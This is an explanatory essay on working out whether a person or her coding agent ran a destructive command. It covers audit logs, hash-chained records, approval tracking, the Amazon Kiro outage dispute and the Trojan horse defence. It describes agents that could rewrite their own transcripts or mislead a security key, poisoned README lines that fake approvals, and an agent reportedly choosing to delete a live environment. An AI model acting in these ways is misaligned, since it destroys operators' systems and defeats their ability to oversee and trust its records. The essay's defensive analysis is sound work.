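The deletion service in the last row would give much better evidence, because nobody could reuse the signature for a different directory. But an ordinary security key has no screen, so Dana has to trust her laptop to show her what she is signing. An agent running under her account might be able to display one directory and send another to the key. A separate device with its own screen would avoid this if she reads what it shows.

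Dana may approve a request without reading it. NIST compares frequent permission requests to attacks that flood people with login prompts until they approve one without thinking. If Dana touches her security key fifty times a day, she will probably touch it when the light blinks, even if she doesn't remember starting anything.

How often she touches the device for her agent's requests affects how much a touch shows about who submitted a command. Suppose she touches it for all of her own deletions and for 30% of those her agent attempts with her key, and that the agent otherwise gets no access. The likelihood ratio of a touch is then 0.3 for agent versus person. If the probability that the agent submitted the deletion was 20% before considering the touch, the touch lowers it to about 7%. If she touches the device every time it blinks, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

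Even if every command required a touch on a security key, and the touch were perfectly reliable, it would show only that a person was present and let the command run. It would not show whether she was submitting her own command or approving an agent's. A keyboard that signed every keystroke could show that an agent did not type the command, but the person could still have typed out something a chatbot wrote. Neither device could record whether she understood what the command would do.

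## When an attribution is good enough to rely on

Suppose that by Friday one record labels Thursday's deletion as the agent's. Before the company acts on the label, it has to decide how far to trust the record. Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system followed its rules and who is responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events from that evidence. By Friday the company can only audit, and it can't add evidence that the laptop and web-1 didn't save on Thursday.

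A label is worth trusting if the writer of the record is independent of the party it describes, people know which commands the record covers, later changes to the record are detectable, and each entry refers to one exact command at one time.

### An independent writer

The agent's own transcript is the fullest account of Thursday, but it lacks the first property. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and finds no counterpart for 65 of them, mostly protections. The kernel keeps an audit log of other programs, whereas a coding agent writes its own transcript to files that its tools can modify. The paper shows that an agent could alter its transcript, but it reports no attack rates, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The Hugging Face intruders did try to tamper with logs, so the possibility isn't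 remote.

Dana can edit the transcript too, and she might prefer that the agent take the blame. The company may not be neutral either. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, design an audit store that the agent can't modify, but they don't try to protect it from an operator who can rewrite it. If Dana disputes the company's account, the company's administrators are that operator, so she would want someone outside the company to hold a copy of the log.

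### Known coverage

An empty approval field in Thursday's record could mean that nobody approved the deletion, that Dana clicked Allow but the harness doesn't log clicks, or that the agent was in a mode that never asks for approval. A reader who doesn't know which of these the record can show shouldn't infer anything from the empty field.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran into this problem on a large scale. They replayed recorded agent runs through a program that checks rules about the order and timing of events, such as a rule that an irreversible action needs an earlier approval. The runs came from three collections that researchers use to test agent security:

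| Collection | Records | With an explicit approval | With real timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 6,899 | 0 | 0 |
| STAC | 483 | 6 | 0 |
| R-Judge | 571 | 2 | 0 |

Without approvals, the rules could only flag risky kinds of action. They flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 29.3% of the harmless runs, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4.

Shah and Kathrotia cite the replay as evidence that agents' traces leave out key fields, but it covers only benchmark recordings, not logs from companies. In AgentDojo the user sends one message at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues also checked τ-bench, where the agent must get the user's confirmation before it changes anything, and found that 1,039 of 1,980 runs contained the user's permission before the change. An approval field is therefore useful only if the harness asks for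 approval.

A company can measure coverage by running harmless test commands through each route an agent might use, such as a direct tool call, a background job and a script, and counting how many appear in the log. If all 300 test commands of one kind appear, the true miss rate is at most about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If the company ran only 10 and all appeared, the miss rate could still be as high as 31%.

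### Detectable changes

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. Dana's shell history is at this level, so if a line is missing, nobody can tell from the file whether someone removed it. At level 1, the system lets programs add entries but not change or remove them. Level 2 links the entries with fingerprints, and level 3 adds signatures.

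The fingerprint $h_i$ at level 2 covers both the new entry $e_i$ and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

$H$ is the hash function that computes each entry's fingerprint. If someone edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one that entry 41 used, and the check fails from there on. But a person who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every later fingerprint. The chain reveals that kind of edit only if another machine has kept a recent fingerprint to compare, or if entries are signed with a key that the editor doesn't have.

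This protection adds little delay. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed and chained record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually needs between 1 and 30 seconds to reply, so Dana wouldn't notice the delay. She might notice the errors, because Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 harmless calls a day would have two or three wrongly flagged each day. Nian and colleagues were testing their own tool, and they acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen the case.

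Most of that delay probably comes from inspecting the calls. Shah and Kathrotia's software mostly writes records and compares identifiers, and its median delays ranged from 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the kind of event. Its records averaged 524 bytes.

### One command at one time

Suppose Dana's agent had asked on Tuesday to delete the release, and she had clicked Allow, but the connection failed. On Wednesday a colleague needed the release and asked everyone to leave it alone. On Thursday the agent resumed its task and deleted the release. An entry reading "approved by dana" would be true, but she gave that approval before her colleague's request. Shah and Kathrotia warn that agents can use one approval several times when they retry, delegate or resume after a crash. Their record therefore includes an ID for the approval and a count of how often the agent has used it.

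An entry should also be tied to something that an attacker can't write. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule for bank transfers that flagged any payee who hadn't appeared earlier in the account data. When they planted one line that looked like a directory entry and named the attacker's account, the rule stopped flagging 94% of the transfers it had caught. They then changed the rule to trust only names returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line no longer worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. Similarly, the words "Dana has approved this" in a README file don't show that Dana approved anything, so a log should count an approval only if it answers a specific request from the harness.

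Mismatched clocks can also cause errors in matching log entries. If the laptop's clock runs a minute ahead of the server's, and Dana and her agent both delete something within that minute, an investigator who matches entries by time alone may pair each command with the wrong entry. It is better to match them by the connection's port number.

The next table applies the four properties to records from Dana's case. The last column shows whether each record has a label to trust.

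| Record | Independent writer | Known coverage | Detectable changes | Exact command and time | Names the submitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell history on web-1 | No | Interactive shells, with exceptions | No | Text, sometimes the time | No |
| Audit log on web-1 | Yes, unless the agent can become root | Program starts, if the rule is loaded | If another machine keeps a copy | Yes | No |
| Agent's transcript | No | Tool calls in that session | No | Usually | Yes |
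| Hook log in a central database | Once the entry has left the laptop | Only if someone has measured it | Depends on the database | Yes, for the tool call | Yes |

The audit log is the most trustworthy of these records, but it doesn't show whether a person or an agent issued a command. The transcript shows this but is easy to change, so matching the two doesn't prove who ran the command. The audit log can confirm that `rm` started at 15:40:05, but Dana could have run it herself and added a tool call with that time to the transcript afterwards. If the model vendor kept a copy of the reply, that would be a better check because neither Dana nor her agent can edit it.

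### When the records are missing

Nian and colleagues also tested a way to identify which agent was responsible without logs. The method slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key, so an auditor who has the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a shared text. With four to six agents working together, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words). In a harder test that removed all the agents' names, it reached 21.5% to 24.5%, while the comparison methods reached at most 4.2%.

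Looking for a model's pattern of word choice wouldn't identify who deleted the release. A short `rm` command gives the model almost no choice of words, so it has hardly any room for a pattern. Even a clear pattern would be evidence of what composed the command, not who submitted it, since Dana could have pasted the line. A missing pattern wouldn't point to a person either, because models leave one only if someone has set them up to do so in advance.

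### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro agent

Recording whether a human or an agent ran a command is worth the trouble only if the answer matters, as it did in early 2026, when Amazon and the Financial Times argued in public over whether a human or an AI was at fault for an outage. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* gives both sides. According to the newspaper's four sources, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system in December 2025, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes.

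Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role, and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* reports that a spokesperson called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

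The two accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. If the sources are right, Kiro composed and submitted the deletion, using permissions that the engineer shouldn't have had. Amazon's statement is about those permissions and who is responsible for them.

They do disagree about the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but whether the AI contributed depends on how likely a person was to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one engineer in 1,000 would have tried to fix the problem by deleting a live environment, and the agent would have done so one time in 20. Both would have needed the misconfigured role, but using the agent would have made the outage 50 times as likely.

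Amazon's remedies seem to reflect both views. It introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which applies whether a person or an AI agent writes the command. According to Jacobs, it also added staff training on its AI tools.

A second dispute followed in March. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports, based on an internal email and briefing obtained by the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing such a rule. It said only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice from one, and it classed that as user error too. A company with such a rule would need to know which changes were AI-assisted, and a junior engineer in a hurry would have a good reason not to disclose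 it.

Outsiders have had to choose between the accounts of anonymous employees and of the company that sells the agent, and neither source is independent. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Amazon's statements had moved from "informing" to "coping". The employees may have had their own reasons to talk, since Jacobs reports scepticism inside Amazon about a target for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week.

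### Does origin matter in Dana's case?

Some engineers would tell Dana's company not to bother working out whether she or her agent was responsible. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", nobody should have that much access to production without peer review. That approach works well on Friday morning, because the company can restore the release from a backup, suspend Dana's SSH key and check what else is missing without knowing who was responsible. Suspending the key stops both Dana and her agent because they share it.

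The company has also decided that account holders are responsible for what their agents do, so Dana is responsible whether she or her agent ran the command. This policy gives her a reason to watch what her agent does, and the company doesn't have to monitor its engineers closely or argue with them about logs.

The policy establishes who answers for the deletion, but the company also needs to know what caused it before giving the key back. If Dana deleted the release because nobody had told her that a colleague had restored it, labeling restored releases would probably prevent a repeat. If the agent followed an instruction in a poisoned README file, a label would not help, and any colleague's agent could read the same file that afternoon.

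Whether discipline is fair depends more on who issued the command, Dana or her agent, than the policy suggests. Typing `rm -rf` without checking is a different mistake from allowing an agent to run any `ssh` command, which may hardly count as a mistake if her manager had told everyone to let their agents work unattended. Dana might accept that she answers for both and still fairly object to a warning for typing a command carelessly when she was in a meeting at the time.

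Shah and Kathrotia distinguish finding the technical source of a failure from allocating legal or organisational responsibility for it. They cite a theoretical result that no rule for dividing responsibility in a mixed team of people and agents can meet four basic requirements at once if the team has enough autonomy and its members keep reacting to one another. Dana's single deletion is a simpler case, but the result might apply to a long session in which she and her agent keep revising each other's work.

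A long investigation probably isn't worth it for a single deletion that a backup can undo. It is worth it if the same thing could happen again or if the company means to punish someone.

### How certain the company needs to be

These decisions need different amounts of evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent submitted the deletion. Suppose that pausing the agent costs $C$ if it wasn't responsible, and leaving it running costs $L$ if it was. Pausing has the lower expected cost when

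$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

If a needless pause wastes 2 hours of work and a misdirected agent would cause 98 hours of repairs, the company should pause the agent whenever the probability that an agent ran the command is above 2%. In the earlier example, a record of a non-interactive shell raised that probability from 20% to 43%, well above the threshold.

The same record leaves a 57% probability that Dana submitted the command. If the company thinks wrongly punishing an engineer is 19 times as bad as wrongly letting one off, it needs to be at least 95% sure before it disciplines her. So one log entry can be enough to pause an agent but far from enough for a written warning. The calculation depends on the starting figure of 20%, which someone has to justify.

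### What audit standards require

Many organisations take their rules for audit records from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls written mainly for US federal systems. Several controls in its fifth revision, from 2020, are relevant to Thursday's deletion. AU-3 requires audit records to establish what happened, when, where, from what source and with what outcome, and to identify those involved. AU-8 covers timestamps. AU-9 requires protection of audit records against unauthorised changes, and an optional enhancement calls for a copy on a physically different system.

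IA-2, the control on unique identification, requires an organisation to identify each user uniquely and to "associate that unique identification with processes acting on behalf of those users". Dana's agent is such a process, so when its commands run with `auid=1000`, the system is doing what the control requires.

The control on non-repudiation, AU-10, is meant to stop people from falsely denying what they did. It requires irrefutable evidence that "an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed certain actions, which each organisation chooses. The wording in parentheses was harmless when such processes mostly carried out their user's instructions. Because of this wording, a log can now satisfy the control without showing whether Dana or her agent deleted the release.

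An enhancement to the catalogue's IA-2 control requires people who share an account to authenticate individually before using it. It is about accounts shared by several people. A stricter auditor could argue that it also applies to Dana and her agent as two users of one account, because the glossary counts a process acting for a person as a kind of user. A company that wants agents to have their own identities would do better to write that rule itself.

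### The Trojan horse defence

Criminal courts faced a similar problem long before coding agents existed. In the Trojan horse defence, the accused accepts that illegal activity took place on the computer but blames a Trojan horse, a malicious program that looks harmless and may let an outsider control the computer.

Two British cases from 2003 show how much the evidence can vary. Prosecutors dropped charges against Julian Green over indecent images on his computer after an expert found several Trojans that could have put them there. Aaron Caffrey, a teenager, was tried over an attack from his computer that disrupted systems at the Port of Houston. Investigators found no Trojan on his computer, but Caffrey argued that the program could have deleted itself after the attack, and the jury acquitted him.

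The prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Caffrey was responsible, and he didn't have to prove that there had been a Trojan. The prosecution's search of the disk was weak evidence that there hadn't been one, because a Trojan might have removed its own traces. This is a problem of coverage, since nobody could say how often such a search would find a self-deleting Trojan.

Dana could similarly argue that her agent did it. Her claim would be more plausible than Caffrey's, because nobody would dispute that the agent was on her laptop, had her key and ran commands every day. But it would help her less, because she chose to run the agent. Even if everyone believed her, she would still have to explain what she had allowed it to do.

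Whether her employer can test the claim depends on what it recorded before Thursday. Her story would be hard to believe if a hook log outside her control had captured all 300 test commands sent by the same route but had no entry for the deletion. If nobody had measured that log's coverage, the missing entry would be weak evidence against her, and the company would be in much the same position as Caffrey's prosecutors.
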